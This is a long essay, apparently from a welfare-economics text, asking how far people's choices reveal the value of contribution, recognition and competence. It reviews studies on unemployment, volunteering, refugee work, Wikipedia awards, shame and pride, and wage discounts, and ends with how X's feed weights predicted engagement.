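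Each agent does better by leasing, whatever the other does. If his colleague doesn't lease, he spends £3,000 and gains £4,000. If his colleague does lease, he spends £3,000 to avoid losing £4,000. So both lease, their standing stays the same, and each is £3,000 poorer. Elster cites a model by the economist Trygve Haavelmo in which everybody may end up worse off by trying to keep up with the neighbours.

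Each agent's choice correctly shows that the car is worth at least £3,000 to him, given what his colleague might do. But if we added the two purchases together, we would report a benefit of at least £6,000 from a contest that left both men worse off. Here choices *overstate* a good, at least when we use them to work out what is good for a group. The error is smaller when the contest produces something useful, as when householders compete to keep their street tidy and get a tidy street, even though they may gain no esteem overall.

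### Goods that come attached to jobs and places

Even when people can choose a job that offers contribution or recognition, they have to take everything else that comes with it. Lopes (2011), in *Why Do People Work?*, explains that some economists think of employment as a "tied sale", in which the worker sells her labour and buys the job's attributes at the same time.

Suppose a woman can earn £34,000 at a hospice or £38,000 at a call centre. The hospice offers more useful work and kinder colleagues, but a longer journey. If she takes the hospice job, we know that the useful work and the colleagues, minus the nuisance of the journey, are worth at least £4,000 a year to her. If she counts the journey as a £2,000 loss, she may value the useful work at £6,000 and not care about the colleagues, or value the colleagues at £6,000 and not care about the useful work.

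Suppose another woman also values the useful work at £6,000 and doesn't care about the colleagues, but would give up £3,000 to avoid the journey. Apart from pay, the hospice job is worth only £3,000 more to her than the call centre job, which pays £4,000 more, so she takes the call centre job. If we ignored the journey, we would think that she valued useful work at less than £4,000. Bundling can therefore make a good look either more or less valuable than it is.

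As with the engineers, data on many workers and jobs would help, but less when two attributes nearly always occur together. Choices between communities are even harder to interpret, because someone who moves to a town where people would appreciate her also changes her rent, her children's school and how often she sees her friends.

Some of what makes a job good also develops only after a person takes it. Lopes cites the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who described how workers turned dull tasks into games. They could hardly have known about the games when they applied, so we can learn little from their choice of job about how much they valued the games.

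### Can a utility function include shared goods?

Lopes thinks the problem is more fundamental than bundling. She uses the term "relational goods" for what people create by dealing with each other as particular individuals, such as good relations between colleagues. These are good only if the people involved share and value them. They also exist only in the interaction, so nobody can select one in advance like a product. She concludes that no model in which individuals maximise their own utility can capture them.

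She gives three reasons. First, feelings are not preferences, because they don't compare one option with another. Second, relatedness is a need that can be fully met, whereas in the standard theory people always want more and their preferences are continuous, without sudden jumps. Third, money and good relationships may be too different for people to trade one for the other. She points out that if wages compensated for everything about a job, even emotional harassment would have a price.

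Economists have nevertheless put several such goods into utility functions. In James Andreoni's 1990 model of charity, a donor gets utility from her own consumption, from the total that a cause receives and from the size of her own gift. Andreoni called the last of these the "warm glow" of giving. Suppose a woman gives £100 a year to a homeless shelter, and the council then taxes her £30 and passes it to the shelter. Without the warm glow, she will cut her gift to £70, which leaves her own consumption and the shelter's income unchanged. If she does get a warm glow, she will cut her gift by less.

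George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton's 2005 model of the workplace includes identity in an employee's utility. An employee who thinks of herself as part of the firm loses utility if she works less hard than she believes such a person should, so the firm can get her to work hard with a smaller bonus.

These models suggest that Lopes's conclusion is too strong. We can even include in a utility function her condition that a friendship is good only if both people value it. Let *a* be 1 if Ann values the friendship and 0 if she doesn't, and define *b* the same way for Ben. If each person's utility includes the term *a* × *b*, the friendship adds nothing to either person's utility unless both value it.

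Lopes is more convincing when she says that needs may break the theory's rules. Suppose a worker always prefers the job with more respect, whatever the pay, and considers pay only when two jobs offer exactly the same respect. If respect and pay can both vary by any amount, no utility function can represent all her preferences. A utility function could still represent any finite list of her choices, so her behaviour might never show that the theory had failed.

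But including a good in a function doesn't tell us how large it is. If nothing Ann does affects *b*, her choices can't show what Ben's friendship is worth to her. Andreoni's warm glow, by contrast, depends on how much the donor gives, whether or not the shelter uses the money well, so a donor could feel it from a gift that contributes nothing.

### What people choose and what they experience

The problems described so far would arise even if people knew exactly what was good for them, but people also make mistakes about it. In 1997 Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin separated two meanings of "utility" that economists had often treated as one. Decision utility is the weight people give an outcome when they choose, and experienced utility is how good the outcome is when they experience it. Revealed preference measures decision utility, and it measures experienced utility only to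 the extent that people predict or remember their experiences correctly.

Choices don't always understate these goods. In a 1993 experiment by Kahneman and three colleagues, volunteers held a hand in painfully cold water for a minute. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for another half-minute while the water warmed slightly. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it involved more pain, apparently because they remembered it as less unpleasant.

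The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson found a related gap between wanting and liking. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in parts of their brains stopped seeking food, but their faces still showed signs of pleasure when they tasted sugar. Berridge and Robinson think the reverse happens in addiction, with people wanting a drug more and more without enjoying it more. Their choices would then overstate how much good the drug does them. Most of this evidence concerns food and drugs, so we can't assume that people's desire for status or attention works the same way.

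Experienced utility is also an imperfect measure of these goods. A man who spends a week with his dying father may feel dreadful most of the time and still be right to think it was one of the most worthwhile things he has done. His decision to stay reflects the week's worth better than a record of his moods would. A gap between choice and experience is evidence of a mistake only when the person was mainly hoping for a good experience.

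### Turning down the work one would enjoy

In *Effort Aversion*, Comerford and Ubel (2013) studied such choices by offering people an easy, dull job or a harder, more enjoyable one. The Fuqua School of Business's *People May Choose Boring Jobs* describes their three studies. In the first, 144 people considered two short jobs at a cultural festival. An usher would publicise the event, escort the performers and clean up after them, while a monitor would only have to alert a security guard if necessary. Most (82%) preferred the usher job, but 36% would take it only if it paid more than the monitor job.

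In the second study, which involved real work, 74 graduate students could either solve word puzzles for almost five minutes or watch others do it. Of the 66% who thought solving the puzzles would be more enjoyable, only 18% were willing to do it even if it paid no more than watching. Comerford and Ubel then assigned the students to jobs according to the wages they had asked for. Those assigned to watch enjoyed themselves less than those who got the puzzles.

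Comerford and Ubel explain this by saying that people focus on effort when they think about wages, so a job that takes more effort seems to deserve more pay, even if it is also more fun. If they are right, this is a serious problem for anyone who uses wages to measure the value of interesting work. Someone looking only at the wages these students asked for would conclude that the puzzles were a burden, when most of the students expected them to be the better option.

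The study has some weaknesses. The students' own demands determined their jobs, so those who ended up watching might have enjoyed the puzzles less anyway. Some students may also have been bargaining. A third study, of 80 people at airports, tested whether thinking about enjoyment before wages helped. People were slightly more likely to choose the job they expected to enjoy when they thought about enjoyment first, but the difference was not statistically significant.

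Timing may also matter. Marcowski, Bialaszek and Winkielman (2025) found that people value an outcome less when they expect to work harder for it, but more when they have already done the work. People usually choose before they make the effort, when competence looks least attractive. But the pattern varies between people, and for some, more effort always makes an outcome more valuable.

### Enjoying work and wishing to be elsewhere

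Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre (1989), in *Optimal experience in work and leisure*, followed 78 working adults for a week and asked them at random moments during the day to report on their experience. They studied "flow", which they defined as facing high challenges with high skills to meet them. This is close to what we have called competence. Most measures of how good a moment was depended more on whether people were in flow than on whether they were working or at leisure, and people reported the great majority of their flow at work.

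Yet Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre also found that people were more motivated in leisure than at work, however good the experience was. If these people chose their hours by how motivated they felt, they would give up some of their best moments for leisure. Their choices would then understate how much they gain from using their skills.

People might still have good reasons to want more free time. In the study, flow generally mattered more than whether people were working, but relaxation and motivation were exceptions. Someone who has worked for forty hours may need an hour's rest more than another hour of flow, even if her average hour at work is better than her average hour at home. People may also resent work because they have to be there, which self-determination theory would call a lack of autonomy. The study shows that motivation is a poor guide to the quality of a moment, but it doesn't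 show that people would be better off working more.

### Underrating kindness and thanks

People who help others may not realise how much difference they make. Kumar and Epley (2022), in *A Little Good Goes an Unexpectedly Long Way*, tested this at a skating rink in Chicago. They gave 84 visitors a cup of hot chocolate each, which they could keep or give to a stranger, and encouraged them to give it away. Seventy-five did. The givers rated how "big" their act was on a scale from 0 to 10 and predicted how the stranger would feel on a scale from −5 to 5, where 0 meant no different from normal. The strangers then answered the same questions.

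| | Givers' answer | Recipients' answer |
|---|---|---|
| How big the act was (0 to 10) | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Recipient's mood (−5 to 5) | 2.7 | 3.5 |

Kumar and Epley think givers concentrate on what they are giving, while recipients also respond to the warmth behind it. In another experiment, MBA students performed acts of kindness, such as buying coffee or offering lifts, and again underestimated the effect on recipients. The students also said they did such things less often than they would like.

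People also tend to underestimate how good their thanks make the recipient feel. In *Undervaluing Gratitude* (Kumar and Epley, 2018), 107 MBA students wrote to thank someone who had made a difference to their lives, and 80 of the recipients described their reactions. The writers predicted that the recipients' mood would average 3.1, but the recipients reported an average of 4.1 on the same scale. The writers also expected the recipients to feel more awkward than they did. Their predictions of mood had almost no correlation with the recipients' answers, so the writers could barely tell whose letter would have the greatest effect.

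These results matter differently for contribution and recognition. If a woman thinks her help would make little difference, she may not offer it, and her choice will then understate how much she could have contributed. If she thinks her thanks would hardly matter, she may not write a thank-you letter, and the man she would have thanked goes without recognition. He has made no choice, so there will be no evidence in his choices of how much he would have valued the letter.

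Some letter recipients never answered, and they may have been the less grateful ones. This can't explain the result at the rink, where every recipient took part. Christian Jarrett, the editor of the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest*, notes that letter writers misjudged the effect just as badly in the experiments where more recipients replied. Kumar and Epley repeated the letter study with 100 people recruited to a laboratory and again found that writers underestimated the effect. But people underestimated recipients' mood by much less when they sent ordinary friendly notes instead of letters of gratitude.

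Recipients may also have given generous answers out of politeness. And the experiments measure how the recipient feels, not what giving is worth to the giver. Kumar and Epley cite more direct evidence about givers from a 2008 experiment. People who received $5 or $20 expected to be happier if they spent it on themselves, but those the researchers told to spend it on someone else ended up happier. Epley and colleagues (2023) argue that mistaken expectations like this can stop people from being as kind as they would like to be.

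### Learning more and feeling that one has learned less

People can also misjudge their own progress. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of teaching physics at Harvard. The researchers randomly divided 149 students into two groups. In one class, the first group tried to solve problems together before the instructor explained the answers, while the second group listened to a polished lecture on the same problems. The groups swapped methods in the next class. Both groups received the same handouts and solutions.

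After each class, the students rated how much they felt they had learned and took a twelve-question test. In the active classes, they scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. A typical student in an active class did better than about two-thirds of those who had heard the lecture, but rated her own learning lower than most of them rated theirs. Students were also more likely to want all their physics classes taught as lectures than as active classes.

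Deslauriers and colleagues think the students mistook the struggle of solving problems for a sign that they weren't learning. Fifteen of the 17 students they interviewed said the active classes were disjointed compared with the lectures. Students who knew more physics beforehand judged their learning more accurately. This suggests a particular difficulty with competence, because people often have to decide whether to pursue a skill before they have acquired it, when they are least able to tell how well they are doing.

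Other studies have produced mixed results. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* found that 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. This fits the Harvard result, although the study compared existing classes, and other differences between them may explain part of the gap. But in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomised trial, medical students felt they learned more in the active sessions. They already had degrees and at least a year of medical training, so they may have been better at judging their own learning. The bias therefore seems to affect some learners and not others.

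Students' misjudgment of active learning can also be corrected. In a later physics course, an instructor spent twenty minutes near the start explaining the evidence for active learning and why it can feel worse than a lecture. At the end of the semester, over 65% of the students said they had become more positive about how well active learning worked. There was no comparison group, so some might have changed their minds without the explanation.

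### Which way the errors go

The table lists each cause and the good it mainly affects. The first five causes are features of the goods, and the rest are features of the people choosing.

| Cause | Good mainly affected | Error if we rely on choices |
|---|---|---|
| The good comes from aiming at something else | Contribution, competence | Understated if people don't foresee it or refuse to count it |
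| People respond to esteem only when they lose it | Recognition | Understated while they have it |
| People compete for a fixed amount of standing | Recognition, through status spending | Overstated when we add up the gains of a whole group |
| The good comes attached to a job or place | All three | Understated or overstated, depending on what comes with it |
| The good depends on how other people respond | Recognition, friendship | Not measured if the chooser can't affect the response |
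| People think extra effort deserves extra pay | Competence | Understated in the wages they ask for |
| People feel less motivated at work even when it goes well | Competence | Possibly understated, unless they need the rest |
| Givers underestimate the effect of kindness and thanks | Contribution, and recognition for others | Understated |
| Learners mistake difficulty for failure | Competence | Understated, mainly among beginners |
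| People want something more than they enjoy it | Drugs, and possibly status or attention | Overstated |

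## How much do these goods matter when measured in other ways?

Choices tend to understate these goods, and researchers have tried to measure by how much. They have asked people how their lives were going before and after they lost or gained work. They have also offered people choices that markets rarely offer, such as a week of work without pay. Other researchers have used wages to put a price on some of these goods.

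### The cost of losing a job

The German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey, asks the same people every year how satisfied they are with their lives as a whole, from 0 (completely dissatisfied) to 10 (completely satisfied). Economists can compare how much a person's answer changes when his circumstances change with how much it changes when his income does. This comparison, called the life-satisfaction method, puts a value on things nobody can buy. In Hanemann's formula, a shopper's purchases depend only on the inner score *u*, but her satisfaction is supposed to follow *T*, her overall utility. A satisfaction survey could therefore detect a good that has no effect on any purchase.

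Winkelmann and Winkelmann (1998), in *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?*, analysed 20,944 answers about satisfaction from West German men aged 20 to 64, given between 1984 and 1989. When a man went from a job to unemployment, his satisfaction fell by an average of 1.19 points. When an unemployed man found a job, it rose by 1.12. It fell by only 0.10 among men who stayed in work. These figures compare each man with himself, so they can't be explained just by gloomy men being more likely to lose their jobs.

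Some of the fall could be due to lost pay. To separate the two, Winkelmann and Winkelmann estimated an equation of this form:

*S* = *α* + *β*₁ × (unemployed) + *β*₂ × ln(household income) + other factors

Here *α* is a man's usual level of satisfaction, and a higher *S* makes him more likely to answer above 7. They estimated *β*₁ at −0.96 and *β*₂ at 0.13. If his household's income halves, *S* falls by 0.13 × ln 2, or 0.09. Unemployment lowers *S* by 0.96, more than ten times as much, even if income stays the same. When they instead counted a man as satisfied if he answered 5 or more, unemployment had about five times the effect of halving his income. *Unemployment*, an earlier version of the study, attributed between 85% and 93% of the total harm from unemployment to things other than money.

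It seems safe to conclude that the non-monetary harm is larger, but not to put a sum on it. Winkelmann and Winkelmann divide 0.96 by 0.13 and report that income would have to rise by a factor of roughly 7 to make up for unemployment. But income enters their equation as a logarithm, so the equation implies multiplying income by *e*^7.4, or about 1,600. With the lower bar, the multiple is about 40. Neither multiple is believable as compensation. Both are large and uncertain because they come from dividing by the effect of changes in household income on satisfaction, which was small and imprecisely measured.

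The study also shows how a choice can mislead an observer. Men who had left their jobs voluntarily became less satisfied too, by 0.89 points, compared with 1.40 for those who had lost theirs through bankruptcy, rationalisation or trouble with a supervisor. Someone who saw only the decision to quit would infer that these men preferred to be without the job. They may have been right to leave, since staying could have been worse. Winkelmann and Winkelmann also suggest that some may have become involuntarily unemployed by the time of the interview.

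Unemployed people lose colleagues, a routine, the use of their skills and their standing with other people at once, so the 0.96 is not the value of any one of these. There is some evidence that standing matters. Men over 50 who had left the labour force, many of them early retirees, were no less satisfied than men in work. The later review *Unemployment and happiness* reports that unemployment hurts more where people strongly believe that everyone ought to work. Both findings would be surprising if the harm came only from not having a job.

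### Can we average satisfaction scores?

Some economists doubt that satisfaction scores can support comparisons like these. In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019), Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argue that survey answers show only the order of people's feelings. We know that 8 is better than 6, but not that the gap between them is the same size as the gap between 4 and 6. Changing the numbers on the scale, while keeping their order, can therefore reverse which group has the higher average.

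Suppose everyone in one town rates their happiness 6, while in another town half the people answer 3 and half answer 8. The averages are 6 and 5.5, so the first town looks happier. But suppose those who answer 8 are so happy that their answer should count as 12. The answers are still in the same order, but the second town's average is now 7.5.

Relabelling the answers could not put the second town's average above the first's if the second town had at least as many people at or below every number on the scale. Bond and Lang reply that the problem remains, because people who give the same answer can differ greatly in how happy they are. A few of those who tick "very happy" might be so happy that they raise their town's true average above the other's.

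We can estimate what it would take for the unemployed to have higher average wellbeing than the employed by treating satisfaction as a bell curve that continues beyond 10. If each extra point multiplies true wellbeing by *e*^*c*, a group with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* has average wellbeing of *e*^(*cμ* + *c*²*σ*²/2). A wider spread of answers raises this average, and the effect grows with *c*. Winkelmann and Winkelmann's figures for 1984 imply a mean of 7.6 and a standard deviation of 1.9 for employed men, and 5.6 and 2.8 for the unemployed. The unemployed have the higher average when *c* is greater than about 0.92. Each point would then have to add 2.5 times as much wellbeing as the point below it, so the step from 9 to 10 would be worth nearly 4,000 times the step from 0 to 1.

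The ranking does depend on an assumption, as Bond and Lang argue, but only an extraordinary one would reverse it here. Less extreme assumptions could reverse smaller gaps between groups. Winkelmann and Winkelmann's main equation also avoids part of the problem, because it models only whether a man answers above 7, which relabelling the scale doesn't change. We can still say that unemployment makes men less likely to be satisfied, even if we can't say how much wellbeing they lose on average.

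Other economists have replied to Bond and Lang. Some compare medians, since stretching a scale doesn't change which person is in the middle. Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer use the time people take to answer, assuming that someone who is clearly "very happy" will say so faster than someone close to the boundary. Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald showed in 2022 that people who give low scores to a job, a partner or a neighbourhood are more likely to leave it later, and that the relationship is close to a straight line. This is hard to explain if the steps on the scale vary wildly in size. In 2025 Kaiser and Anthony Lepinteur checked a large number of published results and found that relabelling could reverse many but not all of them, so it makes sense to check each result separately.

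### Taking a role away and giving one

Volunteers report higher life satisfaction than other people, but contented people may be more willing to volunteer. Meier and Stutzer (2008), in *Is volunteering rewarding in itself?*, avoided this problem by studying the collapse of East Germany. Many clubs and associations disappeared along with the state that had supported them, so people lost their opportunities to volunteer without deciding to stop. Meier and Stutzer found that those who lost their roles became less satisfied relative to people whose volunteering hadn't changed.

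People dispute whether going without contribution is harmful. This evidence suggests that losing it does hurt, though people who have never had it might still not miss it. The effect is hard to separate from other losses, because reunification also put many East Germans out of work and separated them from their colleagues. Someone who used to coach the factory's football team, for example, lost both her usefulness to the players and their company.

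An experiment can keep more of these things constant. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, worked with 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh, where they have no legal right to work. Small areas of the camps were randomly assigned to three groups for eight weeks. People in the work group recorded their neighbours' activities four times a day, about three days a week, and earned 150 taka a day, or roughly 450 taka ($5.30) a week. The cash group got 450 taka a week for answering a five-minute survey, and the control group got 50 taka for the same survey.

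Hussam and colleagues combined measures of depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, sociability, control and stability into one index. Compared with the control group, work raised the index by 0.21 and cash by 0.06, and the effect of cash was too small to distinguish from zero. The job and its pay together reduced the severity of depression by 0.24 standard deviations compared with the control group. A year-long counselling programme in the same camps had reduced it by 0.15.

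Life satisfaction was the only part of the index that didn't follow this pattern. It rose significantly in both the work and the cash groups. If Hussam and colleagues had asked only the German survey's life satisfaction question, they could have missed most of the difference between the effects of work and cash.

The work group's wellbeing also declined by about 0.1 standard deviations for each day since they had last worked, so being called an employee was not enough to sustain it. The clearest sign of why work helped was how people saw their standing in their family. Hussam and colleagues asked people to rank themselves on a scale where 10 was the most respected and valuable member of their family. Work raised this ranking by 0.17 standard deviations more than cash did. Men ranked themselves higher when they had work and lower when they only got money, while women ranked themselves higher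 in both cases.

This looks like contribution and recognition together, since the question covers both respect and the value a person brings. Hussam and colleagues described the work as helping aid organisations plan services, but they found little sign that people cared that it served the community. They didn't vary these features of the job at random, so they can't rule any of them out.

### Working for nothing

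After the eight weeks, Hussam and colleagues offered the workers one more week and asked for the lowest wage they would accept, knowing that the answers could determine what happened. About 70% were willing to work for nothing. The researchers then offered these people up to 200 taka to answer a short survey at the end of the week instead of working. That is more than a day's wage in the experiment and about as much as the average refugee had in savings. In the detailed results, 55% of all the former workers turned down the 200 taka and worked unpaid, but the abstract gives the share who would forgo cash as 66%.

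Revealed preference worked in this case. More than half the workers showed by their choice that a week of part-time work was worth at least 200 taka more to them than the time and effort it took. They knew what the job was like when they chose, and nearly everyone who wanted the extra week completed it.

The refugees' earlier choices would have shown none of this. Only 11% had worked in the previous month, and on an average day the refugees spent eight hours on things like napping or sitting idle. A record of how they spent their time would have suggested a strong taste for leisure, but the law and the checkpoints around the camps had left them little else to choose.

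The result may not hold for other jobs or workers. The job was part-time and fairly light, and the employer rarely docked pay. The women in the sample all had husbands who had agreed to let them take part. Some workers may have hoped that goodwill towards the organisation would lead to another job, although giving a random half of the participants a certificate of employment made no difference to their wellbeing. People with so little to do also probably gain more from a small job than someone who comes home tired gains from a full-time one.

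### How an award changes behaviour

Gallus (2017), in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, tested the effect of recognition on new editors of the German-language Wikipedia. For eleven months she removed vandals and advertisers from the list of newcomers and chose 150 of the rest at random for an award. Winners received a picture of an edelweiss, a message on their page and a place on a public list. The award carried no money, and because most editors use pseudonyms, it was unlikely to help their careers.

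Of the 1,617 newcomers in the award group, 42% were active again in the following month, compared with 35% of the 2,390 who received nothing. The difference shrank to between three and five percentage points over longer periods but lasted for a year. Newcomers who received awards were also more likely to discuss articles with other editors and to help run the project. One recipient wrote that "contributions, even if they may be small, are recognized here".

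Gallus warns against reading too much into a single surprising result. If we had put the chance of such awards working at 10% beforehand, her data should raise it to about 69%, but if we had put it at 1%, they should raise it only to about 17%. Awards also have to stay rare, so Wikipedia couldn't retain all its contributors by giving each of them one.

The experiment shows that recognition changes what people do, but it doesn't measure how much good recognition does them. Out of every hundred newcomers given an award, about 35 would have come back anyway, 58 stayed away despite it, and only seven came back because of it. Any of the other 93 might have been delighted by the award, and their editing record would look the same. Some of the seven may have returned from a sense of duty, like the winner who promised to live up to the honour. Using the seven-point difference to measure the value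 of recognition would treat its effect on *u* as the whole of *T*.

### Paying for recognition, or to avoid it

In *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride*, Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues (2019) put a price on recognition by offering it for sale to 428 members of a YMCA, a charity that runs gyms, in North Carolina. For one month, a donor gave the charity $2 for every day a member came. Some members also joined a recognition programme, which told all the other participants how often each of them had come and how much they had raised.

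Before the month began, the researchers asked each member about eleven possible levels of attendance, such as four visits. For each level, she said whether she would want other people to know and how much of an $8 reward she would give up to get her way. For a small share of members, chosen at random, a computer then drew a price between $0 and $8. If a member had offered more than that price, she got her way and paid the price drawn, not the amount she had offered. If she had offered less, she kept the $8 and her preference had no effect. Under these rules, members did best by answering honestly. If being on the list is worth $3 to a woman and she says $5, the computer might draw $4, and she would pay more than it is worth to her. If she says $1, the computer might draw $2, and she would miss the chance to buy it for less than it is worth to her.

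Almost all members (93%) would pay to hide or show off at least one level of attendance. On average, members would pay about $2 to hide a month without visits and about $2 to show off a month with many. When Butera and colleagues looked only at levels of attendance close to what each member expected, both amounts rose to about $4. The programme also increased attendance by 17%.

Recognition can therefore do harm as well as good. Members suffered more from falling short than they gained from doing well, and the level at which shame turned into pride was above the average attendance. Butera and colleagues estimate that the YMCA programme made members feel worse overall, though a manager who saw only the increase in visits would have called it a success. When they ran similar experiments in which people raised money for the Red Cross, the overall effect was negative for a class of business students,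 about zero for volunteers at Berkeley and positive for an online panel. The *Replication Report* on the Red Cross experiments reproduced the original results.

The YMCA members were paying a few dollars for one month's mention to other gym users. That price may seem low for a good that philosophers consider essential to a decent life, but it doesn't measure what it is worth to a nurse to have her ward think well of her. Butera and colleagues also note that some members may have wanted to join the programme to see other people's attendance, and that members had to predict how they would feel.

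People might also feel awkward about paying to be admired. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) argue that revealed preference has fundamental difficulties when choosing itself causes guilt, pride or anxiety. A private online form probably reduces this problem, but someone who would love to have her name on the list may still not want to be the kind of person who pays for it.

### Trading one part of life against another

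These studies each cover one or two goods. To compare many at once, we need a common unit. For things in shops, prices provide one. Because a shopper's last pound adds the same utility whichever good she spends it on, a small change in her utility is roughly proportional to the changes in what she buys, each multiplied by its price:

Δ*u* ∝ *p*₁Δ*x*₁ + *p*₂Δ*x*₂ + …

National income statistics weight goods by their prices. Meaning, respect and security have no prices, so Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, proposed weighting them by survey answers. They collected 136 aspects of wellbeing from philosophy, psychology and economics, and asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between pairs of imaginary options. One option might offer a little more of one aspect and a little less of another. Suppose a woman would give up 14 points of financial security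 for 10 points of meaning, but wouldn't give up 16. A point of meaning is then worth between 1.4 and 1.6 points of security to her.

Happiness, health and life satisfaction had some of the largest weights, but so did goods that governments measure less often: the wellbeing of one's family, security, freedom of choice, and a moral and meaningful life. Of these, meaning is closest to contribution. When the researchers asked people to vote on policies for the whole country, compassion towards the poor and others who struggle also had a large weight.

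Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) report this group's newest and much larger survey in *What Do People Want?*. They collected more than a million choices over 126 aspects from 3,358 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They also asked people to rate, from 0 to 100, how much of each aspect they currently had. They used the choices to estimate how much one more point of each aspect was worth relative to the others, and checked the results against other ways of estimating preferences.

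Such surveys can in principle solve the problem of the two shoppers with identical receipts. We could ask each of them to choose between a life with more of *q* and a life with more money, a choice no market offers. But they don't have to live with their answers. Benjamin and colleagues admit in the earlier study that it is "surely wrong" to assume that stated preferences are unbiased, for instance because people favour whatever sounds more admirable. They add that people may be stating the preferences they would like to have, and that these may be a better guide to welfare than the preferences they act on. That could be true of a man who says he values his friends but spends his evenings alone, or he might just be giving the answer he thinks he should.

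### What wages show

Wages offer the best case for trusting choices, because people have to live with the job they take. Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) looked at biologists who had received several job offers at about the same time. Only some of the employers would let them publish their research, which is how scientists earn recognition from each other. Comparing offers to the same person, Stern found that jobs with more scientific freedom paid substantially less.

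Stern had to compare offers made to the same biologist because the ablest biologists tend to get offers with both high pay and freedom to publish. If we compare one biologist's job with another's, that freedom doesn't seem to lower pay. Stern could measure the pay biologists gave up only because he had each one's whole choice set, including the offers they turned down. Payroll records don't include rejected offers.

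Other researchers have asked people about hypothetical jobs. Jing Hu and Jacob Hirsh reported in 2017 that people would accept salaries 32% lower for work they found personally meaningful than for work they found meaningless. Nicole Maestas and colleagues asked Americans to choose between pairs of hypothetical jobs and found that frequent opportunities to help the community were worth only a few per cent of pay. The two results are compatible, since Hu and Hirsh compared meaningful work with meaningless work, while Maestas and colleagues compared frequent opportunities with occasional ones.

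These studies show that people's choices can reveal that they value contribution and recognition, at least when they can choose between jobs that offer these goods and jobs that don't. But a wage difference is a market price, which is not the same as the value people place on a good. Suppose four chemists value the freedom to publish at £2,000, £6,000, £9,000 and £20,000 a year, but only two posts allow it. If those posts pay £8,000 a year less than the others, the two chemists who value publishing most will take them. An economist with good data would find the £8,000 difference. That is close to what publishing is worth to the third chemist, who would go elsewhere if the gap grew by more than £1,000, but far below the £20,000 it is worth to the fourth.

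To fill a third post, the gap would have to fall to £6,000 or less, although nobody would value publishing any less. If every employer allowed publishing, there would be no gap to observe, so a good that everyone has at work can look worthless in wage data.

The estimates also leave out anyone who had only one offer, such as a cleaner who can't afford to leave. They don't separate the reasons for a choice either. A biologist may accept lower pay because she loves science, because she wants her peers to know her name, or because publications will get her a better-paid job in five years. In the last case, part of the discount is an investment in future pay, not a price for recognition.

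### Which of these could choices have shown?

The estimates below use different units, such as changes in a satisfaction index and sums of money, so we can't rank the goods by comparing the numbers. Even the sums of money aren't directly comparable, because the same amount means more to a refugee with no savings than to a gym member.

| Study | Good | Main estimate | Could choice data have produced it? |
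|---|---|---|---|
| Winkelmann and Winkelmann | Having work, apart from pay | Unemployment does 5 to 10 times as much damage as halving household income | No. Most of the men whose reasons are known had not chosen to lose their jobs |
| Meier and Stutzer | Contribution through volunteering | People who lost the opportunity became less satisfied | No. The opportunity vanished whatever they chose |
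| Hussam and colleagues, wellbeing survey | Having work, apart from pay | Index up 0.21 with work and 0.06 with the same cash | No. Participants were assigned to groups at random |
| Hussam and colleagues, unpaid week | Having work, apart from pay | 55% turned down 200 taka to work for nothing | Yes, once somebody offered the choice |
| Gallus | Recognition | 42% stayed active with an award, 35% without | Yes, but it measures an effect on behaviour, not a value |
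| Butera and colleagues | Recognition | From about −$4 to +$4 for a month, depending on attendance | Yes, once somebody sold it |
| Benjamin and colleagues | Many aspects of life | Meaning, family and security weigh about as much as happiness | Only hypothetical choices |
| Stern | Recognition and freedom in science | Lower pay in jobs that allow publishing | Yes, if we know which offers people refused |

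Only Gallus used a record that a website keeps anyway, Wikipedia's history of every edit. She gave out awards at random, so she could tell whether people stay because others appreciate them or receive appreciation because they stay. She couldn't have learned this from the edits alone.

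## What do clicks, watch time and purchases leave out?

Anyone can read Wikipedia's edit history, but most platforms keep their records private and use them to decide what each person sees next. They also run randomised experiments on their users, so they could learn about recognition the way Gallus did. But they usually judge the results by engagement, which can rise because people are getting more of what they value or because they find it harder to stop.

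### How a feed ranks posts

In August 2026 X, which used to be Twitter, published the weights it uses to rank posts in its "For You" feed, as Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reported. The software first gathers a few thousand posts that a user might see. A model trained on past behaviour then predicts how likely she is to like each post, reply to it, copy its link, report it and so on. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the code, counts about sixty such predictions for each post. The software multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the results:

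score = *w*₁ × P(like) + *w*₂ × P(reply) + *w*₃ × P(copy link) + …

Suppose a woman follows a newspaper columnist and her local food bank. The columnist has just attacked her profession, and the food bank is asking for help on Saturday mornings. The weights below are from X in August, and the probabilities are invented.

| Action | Weight | Columnist: probability | Columnist: points | Food bank: probability | Food bank: points |
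|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 2% | 0.010 | 10% | 0.050 |
| Reply | 5 | 4% | 0.200 | 1% | 0.050 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.2% | 0.040 |
| Report | −234 | 0.02% | −0.047 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.183 | | 0.140 |

The columnist's post ranks higher because she is more likely to reply to it. But X adds 15 to the reply weight for original posts when the author and the reader follow each other. If the food bank followed her back, the 1% chance that she replies to its post would contribute 0.2 points, and the post would come first with a total of 0.29. The order depends on both her behaviour and the numbers X's engineers chose.

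We can't read the weights directly as X's opinion of what each action is worth. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that they apply to predicted probabilities, not to counts of likes and reports. Some people missed this when X published the weights, and concluded by dividing 234 by 0.5 that one report cancels out 468 likes. Rare actions also need large weights to have any effect on the score.

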